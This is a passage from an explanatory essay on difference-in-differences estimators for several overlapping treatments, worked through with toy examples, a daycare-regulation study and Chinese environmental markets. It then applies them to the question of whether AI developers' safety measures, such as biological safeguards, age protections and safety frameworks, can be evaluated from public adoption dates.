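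The method extends an earlier estimator for a single measure, which de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe in their survey. The earlier estimator allows the effect of that measure to vary but doesn't account for other measures, so for developers A to D it gives +2, the same wrong answer as both regressions.

### What has to move in parallel

The TWFE regression requires parallel trends, across all developers and over the whole panel, in the failures they would have had without any measures. The new estimator requires parallel trends only among developers with the same measures, from one period to the next, in the failures they would have had if they had kept those measures. For example, if a developer with only a request filter adds a monitor, its failures without the monitor would have to have changed by the same amount, in expectation, as those at other developers with only a request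 filter.

Neither assumption implies the other. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille argue that theirs may be more plausible, because developers with the same measures may resemble one another and trends have less time to diverge over a single period. Their assumption can also be used more often, because when there are many measures, few developers spend two periods without any of them, and an estimator based on the no-measure outcome would have no controls.

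The new assumption still restricts how effects can change over time. If failures would also have moved in parallel without any measures, then failures with a filter can move in parallel across the developers that share it only if its average effect changes by the same amount at each of them. That is doubtful when one company installed its filter last month and another installed it three years ago.

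### The earlier examples again

The next table applies the four steps to the developers from the earlier sections.

| Measure and developers | Clean comparison | Estimate | Regression coefficient | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1, A to D | B with A | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Measure 2, A to D | C with A | −10 | −6 | −6 |
| Measure 1, E and F | none | none | +1 | −3 |
| Measure 2, E and F | F with E, period 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
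| Training, G to L | none | none | +1 | −2 |
| The only measure, P and Q | P with Q, period 2 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

Step 1 discards D because it adopts both measures at once. Step 2 discards E because its only possible control, F, already has measure 2 when E adopts measure 1. L adopts training and two filters together, so this method gives no estimate of training's effect.

The method produces estimates for four of the six rows in the table. Each has the right sign and equals the true effect in the cells it covers, but only one equals the ATT. The estimates for F and P cover only the first period with the measure, so they leave out the larger reduction one period later.

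A gap between two estimators does not prove that the regression is biased for the ATT, as the second row also shows. The regression's −6 is the average of measure 2's effects at C and D, while the new estimator gives −10 because it leaves D out. If both trend assumptions hold, a statistically significant gap shows that at least one measure's effect varies, but not which estimate is closer to the ATT.

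### Comparing backward in time

The steps above match developers on the measures they had before the change. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also give a backward version, which matches developers on the measures they have after the change. The analyst starts from the later period and looks at how failures differed one period earlier. This version assumes that failures at developers with the same measures in the later period would have moved in parallel if those developers had also had the same measures in the earlier period.

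| Change at the switcher | Version | Clean control | Period of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| adopts the measure | forward | lacks it in both periods | after the change |
| adopts the measure | backward | has it in both periods | before the change |
| drops the measure | forward | has it in both periods | after the change |
| drops the measure | backward | lacks it in both periods | before the change |

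The backward version is most natural when a developer withdraws a measure. If a developer removes a filter in period 3, another developer that never had the filter can serve as the control, and the comparison estimates the filter's effect in period 2, the last period it was in use.

The backward version is harder to defend for a developer that adopts a measure. Q adopts in period 3, and P has the measure in periods 2 and 3. The backward estimate is (19 − 14) − (20 − 18) = +3, the same number as the forbidden comparison between the two developers. Here it estimates the effect that the measure would have had at Q in period 2, and it is correct if Q's failures with the measure would have fallen by five between periods 2 and 3, as P's did. If the measure would have removed two failures at Q in period 2, the estimate is off by five.

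An analyst who accepts both trend assumptions can average the two versions to gain precision. But when developers mostly adopt measures and rarely drop them, nearly all the added comparisons use controls that already have the measure.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the estimator to a period before the measure could have had an effect. The analyst keeps the same switchers and controls but uses the change in failures one period earlier, and excludes any developer that changed a measure in that earlier period. Suppose failures rose by four at B and by one at A in the period before B adopted measure 1. The placebo estimate is then +3, which suggests that failures were already following different trends at the two developers.

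The test can use only switchers that have an extra earlier period with no changes, so it leaves out some of the data. It can also miss a real difference in trends when there are few developers, and reporting only the estimates that pass it can distort the results. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille therefore point to sensitivity analyses, which use the placebo to judge how far off the main estimate could be. If the trends at A and B might differ by as much as three failures in either direction, an estimate of −2 is compatible with any effect from −5 to +1.

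### Effects that outlast a measure

The basic version assumes that failures depend only on the measures in force at the time. A filter that a company removed last quarter may still affect failures, for example because attackers have not yet returned. The company would then be a poor control, even though it now has the same measures as a company that never had the filter.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille deal with this by treating last period's value of the measure as a separate measure. Their estimator then compares a developer that adopts the filter only with controls that, like it, lacked the filter in the two previous periods. The forward version estimates the effect of having the filter now, but it cannot estimate any remaining effect of having had it earlier.

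The backward comparison can estimate how much of a filter's effect remains after a developer drops it. For example, one developer might have the filter in period 1 but not in periods 2 or 3, while another never has it. If the effect lasts only one period after the filter is dropped, it is gone by period 3, so the backward comparison between periods 3 and 2 gives the effect that remained in period 2. If the effect may last two periods, the developer that dropped the filter and those it is compared with must keep the same measures for one more period, so fewer developers qualify.

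### Measures that build on one another

Governments adopt some policies in a fixed order. For example, American states have legalized medical marijuana before recreational marijuana, and none of these laws passed since the late 1990s has been repealed. For two measures that developers adopt in a fixed order and keep, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's web appendix gives an estimator that allows effects to build up over time.

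In the following example, every developer would have 20 failures in every period without measures. A filter removes two failures at R and S in its first period and five in its second. U has long had the same filter, which removes six failures there in every period. In period 3, R adds a monitor that removes three more.

| Developer | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20, none | 18, filter | 12, filter and monitor |
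| S | 20, none | 18, filter | 15, filter |
| U | 14, filter | 14, filter | 14, filter |
| V | 20, none | 20, none | 20, none |

To estimate the filter's effect, the analyst drops every cell with the monitor and applies a method for a single measure. Comparing R and S with V gives an effect of −2 in the first period of use. R has been dropped by the second period of use, so the analyst compares only S with V, between periods 1 and 3, and gets −5.

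For the monitor, the analyst compares R with S, which adopted the filter on the same date:

(12 − 18) − (15 − 18) = −3.

The four-step estimator would also have used U as a control, because U has the same measures as R in period 2. The average change at S and U is −1.5, so the estimate would have been −6 + 1.5 = −4.5. The extra 1.5 is part of the growth in the filter's effect, which occurs at R and S but not at U.

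Matching on the filter's adoption date works only if the filter's effect changes by the same amount at R and S after they adopt it, though its initial size may differ between them. If the filter had removed seven failures at R in period 3 instead of five, R would have recorded 10 failures and the estimate of the monitor's effect would have been −5, which wrongly includes two failures that the filter removed. Without such an assumption, an analyst can estimate only the two measures' combined effect, which is −8 at R.

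The assumption is partly testable, because the outcomes of developers that adopted the filter together should move in parallel until one of them adds the monitor. Here R adds the monitor one period after the filter, so it has the filter alone for only one period, which is too short a time to compare trends.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille note that, in the marijuana case, every state that passes a recreational law needs a comparison state that passed its medical law in the same year but has not passed a recreational one. When no such state exists, they suggest two stronger assumptions. One is that the filter's effect changes linearly over time at each developer, so the analyst can extend that line past the date the developer adopted the monitor. The other is that the effect changes in the same way at every developer, whatever the adoption date, so the analyst can use any developer that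 has had the filter for the same length of time as a comparison.

If some developers adopt the filter first and others adopt the monitor first, the analyst can group them by order of adoption and estimate five effects: each measure alone, each measure added to the other, and both adopted at once. Comparing these effects may indicate whether the measures duplicate or reinforce each other, but the effects could also differ because different kinds of developer chose different orders.

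Tsai uses the same matching to recover more of the first measure's effect. In period 3, R's combined effect is −8 and the monitor's effect is −3, so the filter's effect at R is −5 if the two effects add up. This subtraction is wrong if the monitor catches some of the same failures as the filter.

*Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025) explains a newer program for treatments that can take several levels and change more than once. It assumes parallel trends among groups with the same treatment in the first period. The program handles one treatment at a time. An analyst could enter the number of measures in force as that treatment, but the estimate would mix their effects.

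### Confidence intervals from a few switchers

The usual confidence intervals assume a large number of developers, so they are poor approximations when only a few can enter the comparisons. Each additional measure makes a match less likely, since even five measures that a developer either has or lacks allow 32 combinations.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille therefore offer an interval with exactly the stated coverage in small samples, under strict conditions. The analyst sorts the comparisons into sets that share the same date, change in the measure and other measures. The effect must be the same for every switcher in a set. The changes in failures that would occur without the measure must be normally distributed, with the same variance in every set, and no developer may appear in two sets. The analyst measures how much changes in failures vary among switchers and among controls, then simulates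 how wide the interval must be given the small number of each. If each set has many developers, the interval remains valid without normality or equal effects.

In the simplest case, one switcher and n clean controls, the method reduces to

estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the changes at the controls and t is the critical value of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The next table assumes that s is two failures per 1,000.

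| Clean controls for one switcher | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be computed |
| 2 | estimate ± 31.1 |
| 3 | estimate ± 9.9 |
| 5 | estimate ± 6.1 |
| 10 | estimate ± 4.7 |
| 20 | estimate ± 4.3 |

The comparison of B with A therefore has no interval. Going from two controls to five narrows the interval greatly, but adding more than ten narrows it little further, because the switcher's own chance variation remains. Even with unlimited controls, the interval for a single switcher would be ± 3.9, so detecting a reduction of two failures would require more switchers.

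Other researchers replace the normality assumption with a ranking. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) covers one treated unit in a staggered design, and draws its controls from units that are never treated or are treated only after the last date the procedure uses. Conformal tests generally measure how unusual the treated unit looks among the controls. With 19 controls and one switcher, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least 19 controls. The paper deals with a single treatment, so an analyst studying several measures would have to restrict the pool to clean controls.

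### The daycare study

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille tested their estimator on Hotz and Xiao's study of American daycare rules, the same study that had the large contamination weights described earlier. The schooling and staffing rules apply to daycare centers but not to people who look after children in their own homes. Stricter rules could move parents to home providers by making centers more expensive, or away from them by making centers better.

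In Hotz and Xiao's regression, each additional year of required schooling reduced the revenue of home providers by about 0.44 million dollars. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille first removed the 12 control variables, because they had too little data to include them in their own estimator, and the coefficient became somewhat larger.

| Method | Effect of one more year of schooling, millions of dollars | 95% interval |
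|---|---|---|
| Original regression, with 12 controls | −0.445 | −0.735 to −0.155 |
| Long regression, without the controls | −0.566 | −0.852 to −0.280 |
| Short regression, schooling only | about −0.02 | −0.114 to 0.074 |
| Forward estimator | −0.029 | −0.821 to 0.807 |
| Average of forward and backward | −0.016 | −0.126 to 0.094 |

The short regression's own weights are much less extreme than the long regression's. Its positive weights sum to 1.759 and its negative weights to −0.759, which is one reason its worst-case bias is smaller.

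The forward estimator uses very little of the data. A schooling minimum was in force in 127 combinations of state and year, and only five of them qualify as switchers: Kentucky, Minnesota, Utah and Vermont in 1992, and Rhode Island in 1997. Together they have 19 control cells. The other 122 drop out for these reasons:

| Why the estimator leaves the cell out | Cells |
|---|---|
| The state had a schooling minimum throughout, with no change that could identify its effect | 93 |
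| Only a backward comparison, or one over a longer period, could cover the cell | 19 |
| The staffing rule changed as well, or no control state started from the same rules | 10 |

Relaxing the method would recover few of the excluded cells. For 14 of the 19 cells in the middle row, an analyst would also have to assume that the staffing rule has a constant effect. Only two cells qualify as switchers for the staffing rule, so de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille did not estimate its effect.

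The forward estimate of −0.029 is too imprecise to refute the original result, because its interval runs from −0.821 to 0.807 and includes the long regression's −0.566. On its own, the estimate is compatible with a large fall in revenue, a large rise, or no effect. The interval is not centered on −0.029 because Rhode Island and Washington each appeared in two sets of comparisons, and removing the overlap moved the estimate to −0.0072. Tests did not reject the normality assumption, with p-values of 0.98 and 0.46 for the two pairs of years. At most one of the five switchers could have had a placebo test, because the other four changed their rules between the first two years in the data.

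The average of the forward and backward versions is more informative. It uses 50 cells from 30 states, and its interval excludes −0.566. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reject the hypothesis that the effect it estimates equals the long regression's coefficient (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the effects of the two rules vary, and that there is no evidence that the original finding is robust to this variation.

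That conclusion depends on the backward trend assumption. The new interval is about a seventh as wide as the forward one, although it is based on only twice as many switchers, probably partly because de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille used the large-sample interval here instead of the exact one. They checked the large-sample interval in simulations with the same pattern of rules and no true effects. It covered zero in 95.4 percent of the data sets with normal errors and 99.3 percent of those with errors drawn from the real data. The interval therefore seems sound, and the remaining doubt is about the trends. The reanalysis removes the support for a large negative effect, but it does not establish that the effect is zero, least of all in the states that never changed their rules.

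### Four overlapping markets in China

Yang and Tol (2025), in *Interactions Between Multiple Environmental Markets*, applied a similar idea to Chinese companies. China introduced trading in pollution permits, carbon permits, energy-use rights and green electricity at different dates and in partly overlapping regions. Yang and Tol used data on listed companies from 2000 to 2024 to estimate how each market affected return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets). They listed which markets each region had in each period and looked for regions that differed by only one market.

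| Market added | Market already in force | Regions adding it | Comparison regions | Effect, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | none | 4 | 16 | −0.618 | 0.248 |
| Carbon | pollution | 3 | 8 | −0.121 | 0.563 |
| Carbon and energy together | none | 2 | 14 | 1.172 | 0.377 |
| Energy | pollution | 2 | 6 | −0.051 | 0.312 |
| Green electricity | carbon | 2 | 2 | −0.352 | 0.291 |
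| Green electricity | pollution | 1 | 5 | 1.097 | 1.083 |

The list of combinations showed, before any estimation, which effects the data could not separate. No region introduced energy-use trading or green electricity trading on its own, so Yang and Tol could not estimate what either does without another market. Sichuan and Fujian introduced carbon and energy trading together, so the estimate of 1.172 is for the two combined.

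The choice of controls changed the results. When Yang and Tol compared green electricity regions with all others, as earlier studies had done, the market appeared to reduce return on assets by a highly significant 1.365 points. The two narrower comparisons gave estimates with opposite signs, and neither was significant.

Yang and Tol's estimates do not support their further inference that an existing pollution market reduces the harm from carbon trading. They infer this because the carbon effect is significant without a pollution market and insignificant with one. But the two estimates differ by about 0.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 if they are independent.

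The comparisons may also be less clean than they were designed to be. The regressions for carbon alone and for carbon with energy both have 33,665 observations, and the group sizes that Yang and Tol report for the two add up to the same total. This suggests that companies in the carbon regions remained among the controls for Sichuan and Fujian. Return on assets was also already rising in the regions that later added carbon to pollution trading and in those that later added green electricity to carbon trading, so the parallel trends assumption is doubtful in both cases.

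The standard errors are probably also too small. Yang and Tol treat companies as independent, but whole regions adopt these markets, and companies in the same region share an economy. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille allowed for this in the daycare data by clustering the regression's standard errors by state. The comparison of green electricity with carbon trading alone has thousands of company records but only two regions on each side. Applying the exact method to regional averages would leave two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.3, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

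## Whether safety measures at AI developers meet the assumptions

The weights and the clean comparisons depend only on adoption dates, so an analyst can work them out for any set of AI developers. Developers' public documents contain enough dates to try this for 2025. The coefficients can be read as effects only if failures would have moved in parallel across developers without the measures, developers don't adopt measures in response to their own failures, and one developer's measures don't change failures at another. The same documents give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

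### Adoption dates at five developers

The table below covers three measures. A safety framework is a public document in which a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By August 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first compared these documents, there were three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI followed before December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a safety framework.

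A developer activates its biological safeguards when it can no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's safeguards, which include classifiers that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of them. Anthropic activated these safeguards on May 22, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). OpenAI activated its equivalent on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and act on the web.

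The age protections are parental controls or a system that estimates a user's age. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) dates those controls to September 29. At Google, Brooks (2025) wrote on July 30 in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* that age estimation would reach a small set of American users over the following few weeks.

| Developer | Safety framework | Biological safeguards | Age protections |
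|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 22, 2025 | none in 2025 |
| OpenAI | by August 2024 | July 17, 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Google | by August 2024 | date not established | about August 2025 |
| Meta | August 2024 to December 2025 | date not established | date not established |
| xAI | August 2024 to December 2025 | date not established | date not established |

We have to exclude Meta and xAI because their only date is given as a sixteen-month range. That leaves three developers over the four quarters of 2025, or 12 cells. All three had a framework throughout, so the developer constants absorb its effect and the regression cannot estimate it. For the other two measures, the missing Google date matters, and we assume for now that Google had no comparable biological safeguards in 2025.

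### The weights and the comparisons

In a regression with both remaining measures, the coefficient on the biological safeguards has these weights:

| Cells | Weight on each effect of the biological safeguards | Weight on each effect of the age protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | 0.4 | |
| Anthropic, third and fourth quarters | 0 | |
| OpenAI, third and fourth quarters | 0.3 | 0.3 |
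| Google, third and fourth quarters | | −0.3 |

None of the weights on the biological safeguards' own effects is negative, but the effect of Anthropic's safeguards has weight only in the quarter they were introduced. The estimate also has considerable contamination from the age protections. If those protections removed five more failures per 1,000 at OpenAI than at Google, the biological safeguards would appear to remove three more per 1,000 than they did. Dropping the age protections from the regression would not change the coefficient, because the two measures happen to be uncorrelated in this table once the fixed effects are included.

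Contamination can also hide a measure's benefit. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards prevented two failures in the first quarter and four in each later quarter, while OpenAI's prevented two in every quarter. The coefficient on the age protections would then be too high by two, so they could appear to have no effect even if they reduced failures.

Suppose instead that Google had biological safeguards all year. The coefficient would be the same number, because Google's constant absorbs any indicator that never changes. But it would now include the effects of Google's safeguards, with weights of 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3 over the four quarters. An analyst who does not know when one company adopted one measure therefore cannot say which effects the coefficient averages.

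Researchers can limit the contamination by choosing an outcome that only one of the measures could affect. For example, parental controls should not affect how many people extract instructions for growing a pathogen, and a measure that has no effect on the outcome at any developer cannot contaminate the estimates for other measures. But such outcomes are rare, so there is less data to work with.

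The estimator that compares only developers whose other measures stay the same can use one of the five cells with biological safeguards and none of the four with age protections. The usable cell is Anthropic in the second quarter, with OpenAI and Google as clean controls. OpenAI changed both measures in the third quarter, so it is neither a valid switcher nor a clean control then. Google adopted only age protections that quarter, but it has no clean control because Anthropic, the other candidate, already had biological safeguards.

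This count depends heavily on how the analyst assigns dates to periods. For example, OpenAI's parental controls were in force for two days of the third quarter, and Anthropic's safeguards were in force for 40 of the 91 days of the second quarter.

| When a measure counts as adopted | Comparisons for biological safeguards | Comparisons for age protections |
|---|---|---|
| in the quarter it starts | Anthropic with OpenAI and Google | none |
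| in the first quarter that it covers more than half of | Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, if Google's rollout began after mid-August | OpenAI with Anthropic |
| in the month it starts | Anthropic with OpenAI and Google; OpenAI with Google | OpenAI with Anthropic |

Monthly data look best, but each comparison would then cover only one month. None of these choices is obviously wrong, and an analyst who tried them all could pick the result they liked best. It would be sensible to set the rule before looking at any failures.

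Adding developers and quarters would help only to a limited extent. Six developers over eight quarters give 48 developer-quarter cells, but in any quarter the developers can have at most six of the 32 possible combinations of five measures. The developer and quarter fixed effects require 13 coefficients. Giving every combination of measures its own coefficient would add 31, so the model would have to estimate 44 coefficients from 48 cells. If developers keep the measures they adopt, at most six developers can switch to each measure, however long the panel runs.

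### Measures that arrive with a new model

Anthropic activated several biological safeguards on the day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, but the table treats them as one measure. Besides the classifiers, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, a reward program for people who report ways around the safeguards, searches of public forums for known attacks, and vetting of users who need an exemption. At the same time, it tightened security against model theft, for example by limiting how much data can leave its network.

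OpenAI's launch was similar. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes the company listing threat modeling, training to refuse dual-use requests, always-on classifiers, monitors and enforcement. OpenAI made further changes simultaneously with its next major model, GPT-5. It treated the reasoning version as highly capable in biology, introduced a new safety training method called safe-completions, and reduced the model's tendency to flatter users.

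A regression cannot separate the effects of safety measures that always start together. It estimates their combined effect, along with the effect of any new model released at the same time. A more capable model may refuse more reliably because it understands requests better, or it may give more dangerous help when it fails. If classifiers are introduced with that model, either change would be included in their estimated effect. A developer that released no new model in the same quarter is therefore a poor control, even if its safety measures match.

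Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety tier and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary one, so it had models with and without the stricter safeguards at the same time. It chose the stricter tier for Opus because Opus was substantially more capable on weapons-related tests. Any difference in failures between the two models would therefore reflect that difference in capability as well as the safeguards.

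The two releases also mean that the safeguards cover only part of Anthropic's cell, and Anthropic reduces coverage further by allowing some users to work without the classifiers' restrictions. If the safeguards remove eight failures per 1,000 conversations where they apply, and they apply to half of the conversations, a yes-or-no indicator gives an effect of −4 per 1,000. This reasonably describes the company's average but understates the safeguards' effect where they apply. An analyst could replace the indicator with the share of conversations covered, if the developer published it.

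### Safeguards that follow capability

Developers time the activation of biological safeguards according to what their models can do. Anthropic activated them for Opus 4 because the model performed clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests and the company could no longer rule out that the safeguards were needed. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for ChatGPT agent, noting that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the capability threshold. Neither company had shown that its model reached the threshold, and both called the step precautionary.

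Adding safeguards when releasing a more capable model is good policy, but it violates the parallel trends assumption. Suppose two developers each have 10 failures per 1,000. One releases a much more capable model that would have 18 without safeguards, but new classifiers prevent eight of them, so its rate stays at 10. The other developer's rate also stays at 10. The difference-in-differences estimate of the classifiers' effect is therefore zero, even though they prevented almost half of the failures.

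A check of earlier trends would not catch this, because the new model causes the break on the adoption date itself. The two developers' outcomes may have moved together for years before then.

"Without the measure" is also ambiguous. According to METR, OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a highly capable model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment. If the developer keeps to such a rule, it would not release the new model without the safeguards. Users would still have the old model, with its 10 failures, so the correct effect of releasing the new model with its safeguards would be zero. The −8 is the effect of the classifiers once the new model is out. A regression coefficient alone doesn't show which of these effects it estimates, so people who disagree about the effect could easily both be right.

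### Protections that follow an incident

OpenAI's age protections have a different history. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company in August 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions on September 11. On September 16, the day of a Senate hearing on harm from chatbots, OpenAI announced that it was working on age prediction. Its parental controls went live two weeks later. *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* (Waters, 2025) also links the announcement to growing scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators. This sequence makes it hard to claim that the timing of the controls was unrelated to incidents, though it does not prove that the lawsuit prompted them.

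Economists call a temporary change in outcomes just before adoption Ashenfelter's dip, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille name it as a case that their assumptions rule out. The filter bought after one bad quarter was an example. Suppose a developer normally has 10 serious incidents a quarter, has 25 by bad luck, and then adopts a measure that does nothing. When its incidents return to 10, comparing it with a developer that stayed at 10 would make the measure appear to have prevented 15 incidents. A placebo test would help here, because it would show incidents rising by 15 just before adoption.

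Safeguards adopted as capability grows look less effective than they are, and those adopted after incidents look more effective than they are. An analyst who puts both in one regression to rank them might well get the ranking backward. This bias matters far more for comparing measures than for finding out whether failures fell.

### Laws that bind every developer

Economists often prefer to study changes that a government imposes, because their timing depends less on any single company. But such laws leave no comparison group for the largest AI developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the main ones. California's SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice have had to comply since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of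 2027.

If a law makes every developer in the panel start a measure in the same quarter, the period fixed effects absorb the measure's indicator, and the regression cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed at that time. California's SB 53 applies its stricter rules only to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies with weaker models are exempt from those rules, but they probably follow different trends, which would make them poor controls.

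Using Meta as a control for the European code would be a mistake, even though it declined to sign. Kodama and Chen explain that Meta is still bound by the underlying AI Act and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The laws also change measures that developers already had. California can now fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company's framework indicator stays at 1.

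### Misuse that moves to another developer

We have assumed so far that each developer's failures depend only on its own measures. But people who want help with something harmful can switch to another chatbot when a filter blocks them, so a filter at one company can raise failures at another.

Suppose developers X and Y each have 20 cases of serious misuse a month. X installs a filter that stops eight of its cases, but the users behind five of them switch to Y and succeed there. Monthly cases fall to 12 at X and rise to 25 at Y. The difference-in-differences estimate is (12 − 20) − (25 − 20) = −13. The filter reduced misuse by eight cases at X but by only three overall, so the estimate is more than four times the actual benefit to the public.

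Spillovers can also shrink an estimate. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Pennsylvanians who cross into New York to buy legal marijuana. New York's law affects them even though Pennsylvania's has not changed. Similarly, an AI developer might learn from a competitor's safeguards. Anthropic published its account partly so that others could learn from it, and if a control developer improved its own filters after reading it, the comparison would understate the effect of Anthropic's safeguards.

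Developers also consider what other developers do when deciding which safety measures to adopt. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines companies that, as a matter of policy, judge a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible. Under such a policy, one company's safeguards may depend on another's. The theorems on the weights and the usual standard errors both assume that developers are independent.

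How much misuse moves between providers has to be measured, and it probably differs by type of harm. A teenager in distress is unlikely to compare providers, but someone trying to get around a filter on biological misuse might try every available model, including ones that run on a private computer with no filter.

### The same label for different systems

An indicator for "age protections" covers at least three different measures. OpenAI lets parents link accounts and restrict features. Google adds content filters for signed-in minors, intended among other things to stop its Gemini chatbot from claiming to be human. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that its consumer services are for adults only. According to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for children, Claude has relied on users to report their own age.

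Which developers count as switchers depends on how age protections are defined. The adoption table counted Anthropic as having none in 2025, but Anthropic had them all along if a minimum age counts. If content filters count, Google's adoption date may be much earlier than August 2025, since THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reports that teenagers could use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023.

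Safety frameworks differ just as much. Of the twelve that METR compared, all describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight set conditions for stopping development of a model. Their contents also change over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. All four still have a framework, so an indicator for having one would not change.

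The formulas can accommodate labels that cover different practices, because they allow a measure's effect to differ in every cell. But as those differences grow, so does the contamination of each estimate by the effects of other measures. "The average effect of having a framework" is also of little use to a regulator who must decide what a framework should contain. Splitting each label into its parts would give clearer definitions, but it would add measures to a panel that already has too many.

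### Announcement dates and effective dates

OpenAI announced age prediction in September 2025 but, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), began rolling it out on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. An analyst working from news reports could easily enter the announcement date instead of the rollout date.

Suppose age prediction removes six failures per 1,000 as soon as it is running, and a control developer never adopts it. The panel covers the five quarters from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If the analyst counts the measure from the third quarter of 2025 but it only starts running in the first quarter of 2026, the regression averages two quarters with no effect and one with an effect of −6, which gives an estimate of −2.

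Recording a measure too late causes a different problem, because the "before" period then already contains part of the effect. Augustin and colleagues show that this biases the two-way fixed effects regression even if the measure has the same effect everywhere. The estimator for switchers is biased as well. In their simplest case, the effect is Δ for everyone, a share p of the people in the last "untreated" period already have the treatment, and the control group is recorded correctly. The estimate is then

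Δ × (1 − p).

Age prediction fits this case fairly well, because teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already received extra protection before January 2026. Suppose they made up 40 percent of teenage users, and the protection removes 10 failures per 1,000 among those who have it. The estimate would then be −6 instead of −10, because only the other 60 percent would gain protection, and researchers could not detect the difference from the failure rates.

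Augustin and colleagues tested their method on Indonesian schools that adopted computer-based exams to prevent cheating. Some schools, around 15 percent in 2018 and up to 30 percent in 2019, seem to have clamped down on cheating before the new exams arrived. Allowing for this made the estimated effect on test scores slightly larger.

Their correction would be hard to apply to AI developers. It assumes that any misdating is confined to the period just before the recorded date and that developers recorded as never adopting really never did. It also uses outcomes from an additional earlier period. The accompanying test checks for misdating in the periods before adoption, but a real difference in trends can produce the same pattern, and Augustin and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart. With only a handful of companies, asking each one when a measure reached which users would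 be better.

### Controlling for capability or usage

More capable models cause much of the trouble, but controlling for capability, perhaps with a benchmark score, creates another problem because safeguards can affect capability. For example, a developer that is not allowed to release a dangerous model without classifiers can release it once the classifiers are ready.

Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study variables of this kind, which matter for the trend in outcomes but also respond to the treatment. Their standard example is a worker's occupation in a study of how losing a job affects earnings. People in different occupations have different earnings trends, so the analyst wants to control for occupation, but losing a job often forces people to change occupations. Economists usually leave such variables out. Caetano and colleagues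 show that leaving them out also biases the estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the variable never mattered.

In a small example with two developers, K and M, each additional point of capability adds one failure per 1,000. K adopts safeguards that remove eight failures per 1,000 and releases a much stronger model. Without the safeguards, K would have released only a modestly stronger model, as M did.

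| Developer | Capability before | Change in capability | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, adopts safeguards | 60 | +10 | +2 |
| M, does not | 60 | +2 | +2 |
| N, does not | 40 | +10 | +10 |

K's failures rose by two and would have risen by two without the safeguards, so the overall effect is zero. An analyst who ignores capability compares K with the average of M and N and estimates an effect of 2 − 6 = −4. An analyst who controls for the actual change in capability predicts a rise of 10 at K and estimates 2 − 10 = −8. An analyst who matches on capability before adoption compares K with M and estimates 2 − 2 = 0.

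The −8 is the effect of the safeguards on the new model, which many people would want to know, but it is not the overall effect that Caetano and colleagues set out to estimate. It is also correct here only because I built the example so that nothing else affects both capability and failures.

One of the two remedies is to match adopters with non-adopters that had the same earlier level of capability. This works if capability would have developed in the same way at both without the measure, or if later capability does not affect the trend once the analyst accounts for the starting level. In the study of job loss, these methods gave estimates about 30 percent smaller than the usual ones, so the choice of method can matter a good deal.

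I doubt that either condition holds for AI developers. A company prepares biological safeguards because it expects its next model to be a large step, while a company with the same score today but no such model in training does not prepare them. The other remedy is to control for the variables that explain this difference, such as planned training runs. Developers rarely publish those, and three or six companies are too few to estimate how capability would have evolved without the safeguards. Caetano and colleagues accept that no such assumption is plausible in some applications, in which case the data do not determine the effect.

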